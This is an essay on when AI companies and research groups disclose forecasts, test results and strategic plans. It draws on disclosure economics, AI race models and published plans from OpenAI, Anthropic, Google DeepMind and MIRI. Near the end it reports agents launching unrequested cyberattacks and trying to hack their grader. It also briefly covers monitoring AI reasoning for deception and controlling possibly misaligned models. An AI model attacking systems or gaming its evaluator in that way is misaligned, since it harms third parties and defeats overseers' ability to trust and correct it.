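If investors were 90% sure that a company had news, the cut-off would fall to about 2.4. Outsiders can therefore put pressure on a company to disclose by showing that it has made a measurement, even if they never see the result. METR's agreement with Anthropic helped in this way because it let METR tell readers whether the company had removed anything.

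Dye's model suits beliefs and forecasts better than it suits test results. Outsiders can be fairly sure that an AI company has tested its own models, but not that its leaders have agreed on when AI will automate research. If senior staff at one company give dates from 2027 to 2035, the company has no official forecast to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a company that has settled on an alarming date and kept it secret. The divided company could publish the range of its staff's views, but its leaders might not want investors or employees to see how deeply they disagree.

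Milgrom recognised that his basic model required buyers to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also examined the case where a buyer has time to consider only some of the facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. An AI company that ran 200 tests on a model could publish the 20 most flattering results without saying anything false. Readers who didn't know about the other 180 wouldn't know how much to discount the 20 they saw.

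### Readers who aren't suspicious enough

Even when everyone knows that a company has news, unravelling depends on readers being suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had revealed. Participants also stated their beliefs, including what senders expected receivers to do.

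Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld information, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' expectations of receivers were accurate on average and closely matched how much they withheld. This suggests that senders withheld information because they correctly expected receivers not to be sceptical enough.

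Even a minority of trusting readers can protect a silent company. In the example of the ten companies, suppose that four in ten investors read nothing into silence and so value any silent company at 5.5. The other investors correctly work out the average value of the companies that are still silent. Unravelling now stops with companies 1, 2 and 3 still silent. Investors value them at 3.4 on average, although their average value is 2.

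People who follow AI for a living may be more suspicious than participants in a short game. But they seldom learn what a silent company was holding back, so they get little feedback on how suspicious to be. METR's reports on Anthropic were unusual in letting them compare a company's public statement with its private estimate.

### Good news for investors, bad news for regulators

Fast progress in AI research makes a company more attractive to investors and more worrying to regulators. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) models a related problem, in which investors and another uninformed party, such as a competitor, both see how a firm chooses to finance itself. The competitor's response affects the firm's profits, so the firm has to consider both audiences.

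Gertner and colleagues found that when a firm has a second audience as well as investors, firms with good news and firms with bad news often make the same choice, so investors learn nothing from it. Economists call this pooling. Earlier work had concentrated on cases where firms with different information make different choices, which lets investors tell them apart.

A regulator could take the competitor's place in this example. Suppose the ten companies' numbers now measure how much AI is speeding up their research. Investors still prefer higher numbers, but the regulator will restrict any company it believes to be at 8 or above, which would cost the company 6.

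At first all ten companies are silent and investors value each at 5.5. Companies 6 and 7 gain by disclosing. Companies 8, 9 and 10 would impress investors by disclosing, but the restrictions would leave them with only 2, 3 and 4, so they stay silent. The silent companies now average 5.25. None of companies 1 to 5 can beat that by disclosing, so the process stops after one round.

Only companies making moderately fast progress disclose it, so silence could mean that a company is struggling or that its progress would alarm a regulator. Smith describes a similar result in a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer, in which a firm discloses only moderate news because very good news might provoke someone to act against it. Investors fear most that a silent company is slow, while regulators fear most that it is fast. If each audience assumed what it feared, every company would disclose, but the two assumptions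 can't both be right.

A company therefore has most to lose from disclosure while regulators are still undecided. Smith's notes include a comparable model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton, in which an established firm wants to keep a new competitor out. The firm may keep quiet about good news while the competitor is hesitating, but if the competitor will probably enter anyway, the firm might as well share the news with investors. By the same logic, an AI company that expects strict regulation whatever it says has less reason to hide its progress.

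### Why forecasts are harder to trust than measurements

Unravelling requires disclosures that readers can check. Grossman contrasted facts such as the weight of a diamond with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to verify because it isn't clear what "best" means. A company's statement that it expects AI to do most of its research by 2028 is more like the doctor's claim. Nobody can check the prediction yet, and only the company's leaders know whether they really expect it to come true.

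Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and readers cannot verify it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that how much such messages can convey depends on how closely the interests of the sender and the reader align.

Suppose a company knows how much AI will speed up its research next year, measured on a scale from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Readers want to know the true figure, but the company wants them to believe a figure one point higher. It can't credibly state an exact number. If it added a point, readers would learn to subtract one, so it would add two, and soon readers would learn nothing from the number.

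The company can still credibly make one of two broad statements: "slow" if the figure is below 3, and "fast" if it is above 3. Readers who hear "slow" will guess 1.5, the middle of that range, and readers who hear "fast" will guess 6.5. A company at exactly 3 wants readers to believe 4, which is 2.5 away from both guesses, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. A company below 3 does better by saying "slow" and one above 3 does better by saying "fast", so neither gains by lying.

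If the company wanted to exaggerate by only half a point, it could credibly use three statements. If it wanted to exaggerate by 2.5 points or more, readers should ignore what it says. Readers learn more when a company says something it would rather not say. In the example, "slow" narrows the figure to a range of three points, but "fast" leaves a range of seven.

A forecast is easier to trust if it has a date and a clear test, because readers can eventually check it. Grossman pointed out that sellers can use warranties when buyers can't verify quality directly. A carmaker may not be able to prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down, and buyers should be wary of a carmaker that refuses. Similarly, an organisation that publishes a precise forecast risks its reputation if the forecast is wrong.

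Organisations avoid precise forecasts partly because even an excellent forecaster will often see the less likely outcome happen, and journalists and rivals can present each case as a mistake. A vague statement avoids this embarrassment. Readers could make precision less risky by judging an organisation on its whole record, but a company publishing its first forecast has no record.

### Are companies' warnings just marketing?

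Some critics think that AI companies' interests differ so much from the public's that their warnings mean very little. In September 2026 Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing for slower AI development. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, setting common rules for companies in democratic countries, and coordinating with China.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that all of these proposals would benefit Anthropic. For example, Anthropic wants the government to require rivals to adopt testing practices that the company already follows. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine, but writes, "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

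Karpf also thinks nobody can read the essay neutrally. People who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership, and people who think he is a huckster will see more salesmanship. This is a familiar problem with cheap talk, since readers cannot tell from the message itself whether to trust the sender.

The charge that companies' warnings are marketing is a good reason to give them less weight, but it is not evidence that they are false. A company that always announces fast progress is like the one that always told the funder "short". Readers should ignore its announcements and rely on other evidence, rather than conclude that AI is advancing slowly.

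If the warnings were only marketing, we would also expect companies to consistently overstate their progress, but the evidence for this is mixed. Todd's comparison of forecasts found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. Anthropic's public risk report in August made the company's research speed-up sound smaller than it had privately estimated, which a company trying to impress investors would not have done.

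By November, Anthropic was warning potential investors in its S-1 that it might imminently meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company may have had new evidence by then. But the August report was about risk and the S-1 was for investors, so the two-audience problem could also explain the difference in emphasis. Statements in an S-1 carry some legal risk because investors can sue if they are misleading, although a warning that something "may" happen is hard to prove false.

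Defenders of the companies can also point out that calling your own product dangerous is an odd way to sell it, since it invites regulation. Karpf answers that the regulation Anthropic wants would give it an advantage over its rivals. This is plausible for rules Anthropic already follows, but less convincing for measures that could set the company back, such as its six-week delay to pretraining, which gives rivals time to catch up. Unless Anthropic is comfortably ahead, the delay is better evidence of real concern than an essay is.

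## When can publishing this information do harm?

Companies guard trade secrets to protect themselves, but organisations also withhold information because they think publishing it would hurt other people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk of harm from spreading true information. Instructions for making a weapon are an obvious example, but it is less clear how a forecast or a statement about a company's progress could be dangerous.

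### How knowing who is ahead can raise the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, x, between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

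A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters. When µ is small, a weak team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team with full safety gives up 0.01 of it, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.005. The two effects cancel, so neither team gains by cutting safety and the chance of disaster is zero.

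If each team knows only its own capability, x, its best choice is a safety level of x/(1 + e), which here is x/2. A strong team can be careful because it is probably ahead, whereas a weak one will probably lose unless it takes risks. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

Finally, suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and call the gap between them Δ. To overtake the leader, the weaker team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. Since e = 1, it gets nothing by losing and will accept almost any risk to win. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its own safety to Δ, because the weaker team would then need a safety level below zero to overtake it. With less enmity, the weaker team gives up sooner, and the leader can choose Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible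 pairs of teams, the chance of disaster when e = 1 is 5/12, or about 42%.

A leader with a capability of 1.2 that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.9, it cuts its safety level to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If it learns that its rival's capability is 0.1, it can take every precaution. Knowing a rival's capability makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer, and in this example the first effect is larger.

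The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, µ = 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When capability matters a great deal, as in the second row, publication makes the race about seven times as dangerous. It allows a disaster whenever the teams are close in capability, rather than only in the rare case where both are weak. Publication makes the race safer in the third row, where capability matters so little that even the strongest possible team would choose a safety level of just one third if it knew only its own capability.

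Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but AI companies test their own models and can't forget the results, so their choice is between the last two columns. The danger in this model comes only from teams knowing who is ahead, because no team learns anything that helps it build AI.

### Which assumptions reverse the result

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. In its model, a team that leads by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−md)), where e is now the mathematical constant (about 2.718) and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99% if m is 10.

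For one set of values with high enmity, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6, and safer below that. Closely matched teams cut safety because a small advantage decides the race, and luck makes a small advantage less decisive. Public knowledge still helps by showing a team far behind that taking risks is futile.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible Soviet figures might have prevented this rush. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans saw that they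 were narrowly behind and sped up a programme they had neglected.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, and some fit it only loosely. The paper cites South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a small gap that stayed safe because nobody knew about it, but South Africa built only six weapons and was never close to the superpowers.

Decisiveness is hard to measure for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect fast, certain progress probably also believe that the race is decisive, which is more likely near the end than at the beginning. By that reasoning, publishing who is ahead is riskier in 2026 than it was when the technology was less certain. They also warn that unfounded hype could cause needless risk-taking, and give the example of media excitement about human-level AI, which experts at the time thought was decades away. Most forecasters have since turned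 out to be too cautious, so a company that kept quiet to avoid spreading hype might have withheld an accurate warning.

The harm also depends on how hostile rivals are to each other. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology. In the model, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the model as showing, more broadly, that a large gap between states lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The most dangerous news to publish could therefore be that a bitter rival is far ahead.

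Agreements also affect whether publishing does harm. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Each side does better by keeping the deal, so neither needs an outside authority to enforce it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy can hinder such agreements by making it harder to build trust.

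The models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu also assume that every team knows exactly how dangerous it is to cut safety, but real developers don't know this. If a company published evidence that a common training method was riskier than people thought, its rivals might become more careful, and neither model could show this benefit. The models are a reason for caution about publishing relative positions, such as OpenAI's loss figures or Anthropic's scores for its internal models, but they are much less informative about publishing evidence of risk.

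### Openness about science, capabilities and plans

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) argued that different kinds of openness have different effects. Releasing code and scientific ideas mostly benefits society in the short term, because more people can use them. Bostrom worried about the final stage before very advanced AI. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and the race between them becomes closer.

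Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test safety controls after its AI is otherwise ready. With a year's lead, it can wait and still go first, but with a month's lead, waiting would let a less careful rival go first. The same problem arises with a safety measure that makes an AI run more slowly.

Bostrom thought that sharing safety methods was unambiguously good, provided it didn't reveal too much else. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety work, because a developer soon finds out if its AI can't do a task but can more easily fool itself about whether the AI is safe.

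He thought openness about capabilities and expected progress would have mixed effects. It helps society prepare and lets people invest more in safety when the danger is greatest. It could also help a government see when to take control of a leading AI project, which may be good or bad. He cited the race model by Armstrong and colleagues as a counterargument to openness.

He generally welcomed openness about a project's goals, plans and governance. People can support projects whose aims they share, and rivals who expect to benefit from someone else's success have less reason to cut corners. On this view, strategic bets are safer for a company to publish than forecasts, and forecasts are safer than methods.

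In practice the categories overlap. A company that explains why it is spending half its computing power on one training method discloses a plan but also tells rivals which method it thinks will work. An organisation can follow Bostrom's advice only as far as it can reveal one kind of information without revealing another.

He also considered whether developers could be open early and secretive later, since rivals will have learned today's methods anyway by the time the race is critical. But this weakens one of the main arguments for openness. If a developer can become secretive whenever it likes, its early openness doesn't reassure anyone that it will share the benefits of advanced AI.

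### Technical findings that speed up rivals

An organisation can reduce the risk from technical findings by publishing its conclusions without its methods, as METR largely did in its assessment of Anthropic. It can also follow Muehlhauser's advice and say what it has left out, but outsiders still can't find mistakes in an argument they haven't seen.

Another remedy is to delay publication, since publishing a method gives rivals little once they have discovered it themselves. But the information will then be out of date. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a figure published six months late is too low by a factor of nearly three.

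The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, went further than either of these. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit. AI researchers routinely posted their papers online at the time, and Axios described MIRI's policy as the most extreme reaction it had seen so far (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018).

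One of Soares's reasons was that he couldn't predict which safety ideas would also make AI more capable. He compared two earlier pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic puts limits on the error in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be harmless. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI's ideas might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

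Soares also thought secrecy would help the research itself. Staff had been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share, and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing for outsiders took time, and he doubted they would gain much from half-finished ideas. He compared such ideas to the physicist Michael Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell distilled the subject into a few equations.

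MIRI expected substantial drawbacks from withholding its research. It would be harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism and show donors that its work was worth funding. Other researchers would lose the benefit of its insights, and would be more likely to waste time rediscovering them the longer it waited to publish. A reader's response, *On MIRI's new research directions*, said the policy was sensible for a group focused on research but very bad for outreach and for building a wider field.

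Two years later, Soares reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Most of MIRI's other research was still secret by default. MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year, so the loss of funding he had feared was not obvious.

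Nobody can tell whether the research would have succeeded if it had been done in public. But outsiders couldn't check the theory for flaws, and the announcement didn't give them enough detail to avoid repeating the work. Secrecy about failed research is particularly wasteful, because a method that doesn't work is less likely to help a rival.

MIRI's 2024 strategy update moved policy and public communication ahead of research and called candour a good default. It also reported an autumn 2023 poll, answered by most of MIRI's researchers, in which the median forecast was that AI would reach a general, roughly human level in nine years. MIRI became more open about its beliefs and strategy, but didn't announce that it was opening up its research. Beliefs and strategy are much closer to the kinds of information that Bostrom thought safer to publish.

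### Signals that a goal is within reach

Publishing a conclusion without the methods can still do harm if the conclusion is what rivals want to know. A company that announces that AI has doubled its research speed shows competitors that the investment is worthwhile, even if it explains nothing else. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that merely demonstrating that something is possible can intensify competition.

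How much harm publication does depends on what rivals already know. Other frontier companies can measure how their internal models affect their own research, but the public can't, so the public will often learn more from a published capability figure than those companies do. The danger is greater if only one company has tried something, or if the news leads a government to start its own project.

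Companies could reduce this danger by giving their figures to a neutral party that publishes only a combined result. The public would learn how close the technology was but not who was ahead, so the figure would add less to the knowledge that drives the race model. But aggregation works poorly when there are few companies. If two companies report and the neutral party publishes their average, each can work out the other's figure. With three, each learns the average of the other two. Outsiders also can't hold any particular company responsible for what the combined figure shows.

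A company could also tell only officials and evaluators, who could prepare defences or inspect the company. Students choosing careers and funders choosing programmes would still have to guess. Telling more people makes the information more useful but also more likely to leak.

### Forecasts that draw in investment

If a research group publishes a warning, backed by good evidence, that AI will automate research within two years, legislators may hurry to prepare, but investors may also give AI companies more money to get there sooner. That money could speed up development and leave less time for safety work.

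It is hard to know how often published forecasts attract investment. Investors can already see companies' sales and try their products, so a nonprofit's forecast probably adds little to what they know. A forecast from a company preparing to sell shares could influence them more, but such a company publishes partly to attract investment, so it is unlikely to withhold the forecast for that reason.

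The remedies also have particularly serious drawbacks for forecasts. Delay removes the advance notice that makes a forecast useful. If a company shares a forecast with only a select group, the public can't score it afterwards, and the recipients could profit from it. Bostrom notes that someone who learns before others that an important technology has become feasible can make money by trading on it. Fear of attracting investment is therefore a weak reason to withhold a forecast, unless the forecaster has unusual influence over investors and the public would learn little from the forecast.

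### Estimates that everyone copies

In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed that even an honest public forecast can lead people to make worse decisions. In their model, people want to be right but also want to act like everyone else. Each person has some private information and sees the same public forecast. Because everyone sees the forecast, it helps each person predict what others will do, so people give it more weight than its accuracy deserves.

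Suppose that funders are estimating when AI will automate research. Each has an independent estimate that is typically wrong by one year, and a company publishes a forecast that is typically wrong by four. A funder who cared only about accuracy would give the company's forecast about 6% of the weight. If funders care three times as much about matching one another as about being right, they give it 20%. Their average squared error is then:

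0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 4² = 1.28

Without the company's forecast it would have been 1, so publication has made the funders less accurate and more likely to be wrong together.

But if the company's forecast is also typically wrong by only one year, the funders give it 80% of the weight and their error falls to 0.68. They still rely on it too much, but it is accurate enough to help them anyway. In 2006 the economist Lars Svensson pointed out that the harmful case is narrow, because in Morris and Shin's model, making a public forecast slightly more accurate can do harm only if its typical error is at least 2.8 times that of people's private information.

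Few outsiders know more about AI progress than the companies do, so the argument seldom justifies hiding a company's measurements. It is more relevant when readers have good knowledge of their own. For example, hospital managers may know better than any AI forecaster how quickly their staff will adopt new tools, but might follow a famous forecast because they expect other hospitals to follow it. Morris and Shin also assumed that society gains nothing when people match one another's actions. But if several companies need to adopt the same safety rule at the same time, a shared forecast can be useful even if it is imperfect.

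Forecasters could limit copying by restricting who sees an estimate. In 2008 Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann found that releasing information to only part of the audience can reduce overreaction, but the people left out then have less information to plan with. A more open approach is to publish the evidence and several people's separate forecasts instead of a single number. In November the AI Futures Project published a range of estimates, which showed that even close colleagues disagreed. Readers who need one figure for a budget still have to choose, and many may pick the best-known forecaster's.

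## What have organisations said about their plans, and why they chose them?

Bostrom thought plans were among the safer things for an AI project to publish, and outsiders have been asking for them since 2022. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all responded by publishing something about their plans. They give more detail about how they hope to make AI safe than about why they are building it at their present speed or what would make them stop.

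### The 2022 challenge

OpenAI's August 2022 post "Our approach to alignment research" set out its plan for alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. OpenAI planned to train models on human feedback, then train models to help people judge work that is too hard to check unaided, and eventually have AI do most alignment research. It was betting that AI would become useful for this research before it became dangerous, and that people would find the research easier to check than to produce. OpenAI acknowledged that the weakest model capable of helping might already be too dangerous to trust, in which case the company would get little help from its own systems.

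In December 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI responded to OpenAI's plan in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that is generally at least as capable as people.) Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind, the other leading developers that had said they were worried about human extinction, to publish their own plans.

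They didn't expect any plan to survive unchanged. They wanted one mainly because writing a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions. When new information undermines an assumption, the organisation can then see which other decisions depended on it. They also wanted researchers to debate the plans, and companies to compete to produce the most sensible one.

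Bensinger accepted two reasons for a company to be vague about its plan. It might leave out ideas that would sound absurd without a long explanation, because a bad first impression could permanently turn people against them. It might also leave out anything that would help others build more capable AI. The plan could have branches for different outcomes, but it had to be much more concrete than building AGI and expecting to be especially careful once it existed.

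Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan, rather than one they were hiding. A reader replied that they would be surprised if either organisation had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if its staff had never agreed on a view or written it down. As in Dye's model, outsiders couldn't tell which of these explanations was true.

### OpenAI's case for gradual release

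OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published "Planning for AGI and beyond" in February 2023. OpenAI was betting that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would be safer than developing them in secret and releasing a very powerful one suddenly. Altman assumed that people and institutions would adapt with experience, and that researchers would do their best safety work on the most capable models. He also thought developers might need to slow down together at critical moments. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits, for instance because releases were speeding up an unsafe race, but he didn't say how OpenAI would measure this.

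Altman had shown a draft to Soares, who later published his line-by-line comments. Soares welcomed many of the sentiments but doubted that experience with weak systems would prepare anyone for problems that first appear when AI is powerful enough to be catastrophic. He also said the promise to change plans was too vague for him to understand. Altman added the words "around continuous deployment", which narrowed the promise but didn't explain what would trigger a change.

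A sentence in the draft also referred to the 2022 alignment plan. Soares commented that the plan basically wouldn't work unless the early systems were already very well aligned, and Altman deleted the sentence. Readers can't tell whether he had begun to doubt the plan or just wanted a shorter post. That July, OpenAI set up a team to carry out much the same plan, promising it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, and disbanded it ten months later.

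Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's post to an imaginary statement from ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might be grateful, but would wonder how the company would know when that had happened, why it thought it hadn't happened yet, and whether it would keep pumping oil until then.

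Alexander also pointed out that Altman's argument didn't justify OpenAI's speed. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release a model, wait until people had adapted to it, and only then release another. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. He therefore tried to guess the company's unstated reasons, and came up with three:

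- **Saving the lead for later.** Suppose careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones. They can afford to slow down by two years in total, and should wait until there are nearly dangerous models to study, because researchers will learn more from those than from chatbots.
- **Using up the easy improvements.** If researchers find the best algorithms early, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
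- **Getting a warning in time.** A frightening but limited accident might persuade governments to act, and it would be better for this to happen five years before superintelligence than five months before.

He doubted all three. No company had kept a lead for long, and alignment researchers told him they already had more than enough to study. The arguments also relied on companies becoming much more careful just when their models became most valuable. Kaplan's account that better algorithms were still driving most recent progress has since weakened the second argument in particular.

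Alexander still thought people should thank OpenAI and help it make its promises firmer. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. But the charter didn't specify who would estimate that chance or decide which rivals qualified. Alexander wanted OpenAI to settle these questions in advance so that it couldn't reinterpret the commitment later.

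### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic gave another reason for its bet on staying at the frontier in "Core Views on AI Safety", published in March 2023. It argued that the most important safety research can't be done without frontier models. The company assumed that some dangers appear only in very capable models, and that some promising safety methods work only on large ones. It acknowledged that building such models could also speed up AI development.

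Anthropic said it didn't know how difficult alignment would be, so it described what it would do in three cases. In the optimistic case, existing methods are nearly enough, and the company can focus on preventing misuse and making AI beneficial. In the intermediate case, a catastrophe is possible, but a lot of research can prevent it. In the pessimistic case, nobody can reliably control an AI more capable than people, and Anthropic would collect evidence of this and press the world's institutions to prevent anyone from building one.

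This was close to the branching plan Bensinger had requested, and it was more specific than Altman's account about what would change the company's course. But it lacked a test for telling the cases apart. Anthropic warned that signs of the pessimistic case might be sudden and hard to spot, so a reader couldn't name a result that would oblige the company to announce that it was in that case.

### Requests for a plainer answer

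In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April, Akash Wasil and Siméon Campos asked AI companies to state their views on a pause and explain their reasons, a much smaller task than publishing a whole plan. Altman gave a partial answer at an event that month, saying the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5.

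Dario Amodei gave Anthropic's explanation more than three years later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to study the dangers of later AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

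This is very similar to the first argument Alexander had guessed. His reply also applies to it, since researchers had told him in 2023 that they had plenty to do, and Soares thought there were years of alignment work to catch up on. If Anthropic had published the argument at the time, its critics could have listed the work they would do during a pause, and the company could have explained why that work wouldn't help.

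In October 2023 the researcher Peter Barnett asked companies to tell the public and policymakers explicitly why they were building AGI, and which observations would lead them to stop. The companies' leaders had said that AGI might cause human extinction and that they didn't yet know how to control it. Barnett could think of reasons for building it anyway, such as fear that a less careful company or another country would get there first.

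In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gave three reasons for continuing to develop AI: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He therefore ruled out, for now, the pessimistic scenario in which AI can't be built safely, but he didn't name an observation that would make Anthropic reconsider it.

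In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued in "What's the short timeline plan?" that AI could plausibly replace top AI researchers by 2027, and that companies should publish concrete plans for that possibility. He wrote that the plans should assume no major breakthroughs in alignment. At a minimum, he wanted them to explain how a company will stop others from stealing its models, and how it will make sure that the first AI to do much of its safety research isn't secretly working towards other goals.

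Hobbhahn sketched such a plan himself. Under it, developers would, for example, keep training models whose written reasoning people can read, so that monitors could check it for signs of deception. His request addressed a gap, because a company can agree with every long-term aim in a document like "Core Views" and still not know what it would do if it had only two years.

### Google DeepMind names its assumptions

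In March 2023 two members of DeepMind's alignment team, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah, shared their personal views on the team's strategy. Google DeepMind published a much fuller account in April 2025, a 145-page paper called "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security".

The plan has two layers of defence against misaligned AI. Developers first try to train a model to behave well, using AI to help people oversee tasks they can't judge alone. In case this training fails, they also limit the model's access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be working against the company.

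Shah and his co-authors listed five assumptions behind the plan:

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| Researchers will keep using broadly the same methods to build AI | Safety measures can be designed for today's kind of models |
| AI won't stop improving when it reaches human ability | People will need help overseeing AI that outperforms them |
| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, and it could be by 2030 | Developers need measures they can adopt quickly |
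| AI may speed up AI research | There may be little time to respond to new problems |
| Gradual increases in computing power and research effort won't cause sudden jumps in capability | Developers can test measures on weaker models first |

A critic can therefore challenge one assumption and see which part of the plan would fail without it. The fifth assumption is especially important, because if a small increase in computing power produced a far more capable model, tests on the previous model would be a poor guide to the new one. This assumption concerns progress per unit of input, not per month. If AI makes research several times faster, capability could rise smoothly with each unit of research and still rise too quickly for testers to keep up.

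As a list of assumptions, this is the best answer to the 2022 challenge. But it is a plan for safety research, and doesn't explain why Google should be building AGI or what would make the company stop.

### Dario Amodei's change of mind

Amodei's essays from 2026 are the clearest example of a frontier company's leader publicly revising a strategic belief. In January, in "The Adolescence of Technology", he called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because the basic method for building it was simple and authoritarian countries would carry on if democratic ones slowed down. He thought a slight slowdown might be possible if democracies first slowed their rivals by denying them computer chips. A passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* advised governments and companies to intervene "as surgically as possible".

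By June Anthropic had become more worried. It asked developers to build a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause AI development in case AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

In September Amodei wrote that developers must slow down now. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including attacks connected with Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months.

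This meets the definition of an update because Amodei explained which information changed his view. Outsiders could check parts of it. METR had already investigated the OpenAI incident, and its November assessment of Anthropic later supported the claim about faster progress. But Amodei gave no probabilities when describing what convinced him, so readers can't tell how much each reason moved him.

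Both reasons are about the danger of moving fast. Neither makes China more likely to slow down too, and in January his main objection to a slowdown was that China would not. He dealt with that objection by keeping much of his earlier position, still calling a pause infeasible and undesirable in Part 2 and wanting to maintain export controls while seeking an agreement with China. Readers who had rejected a slowdown because of China therefore had little reason to change their minds, even if they agreed with him about the danger.

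In the first essay, Anthropic committed to giving embedded outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, without waiting for anyone else to act. Amodei's other proposals, for common rules and international coordination, depended on other people.

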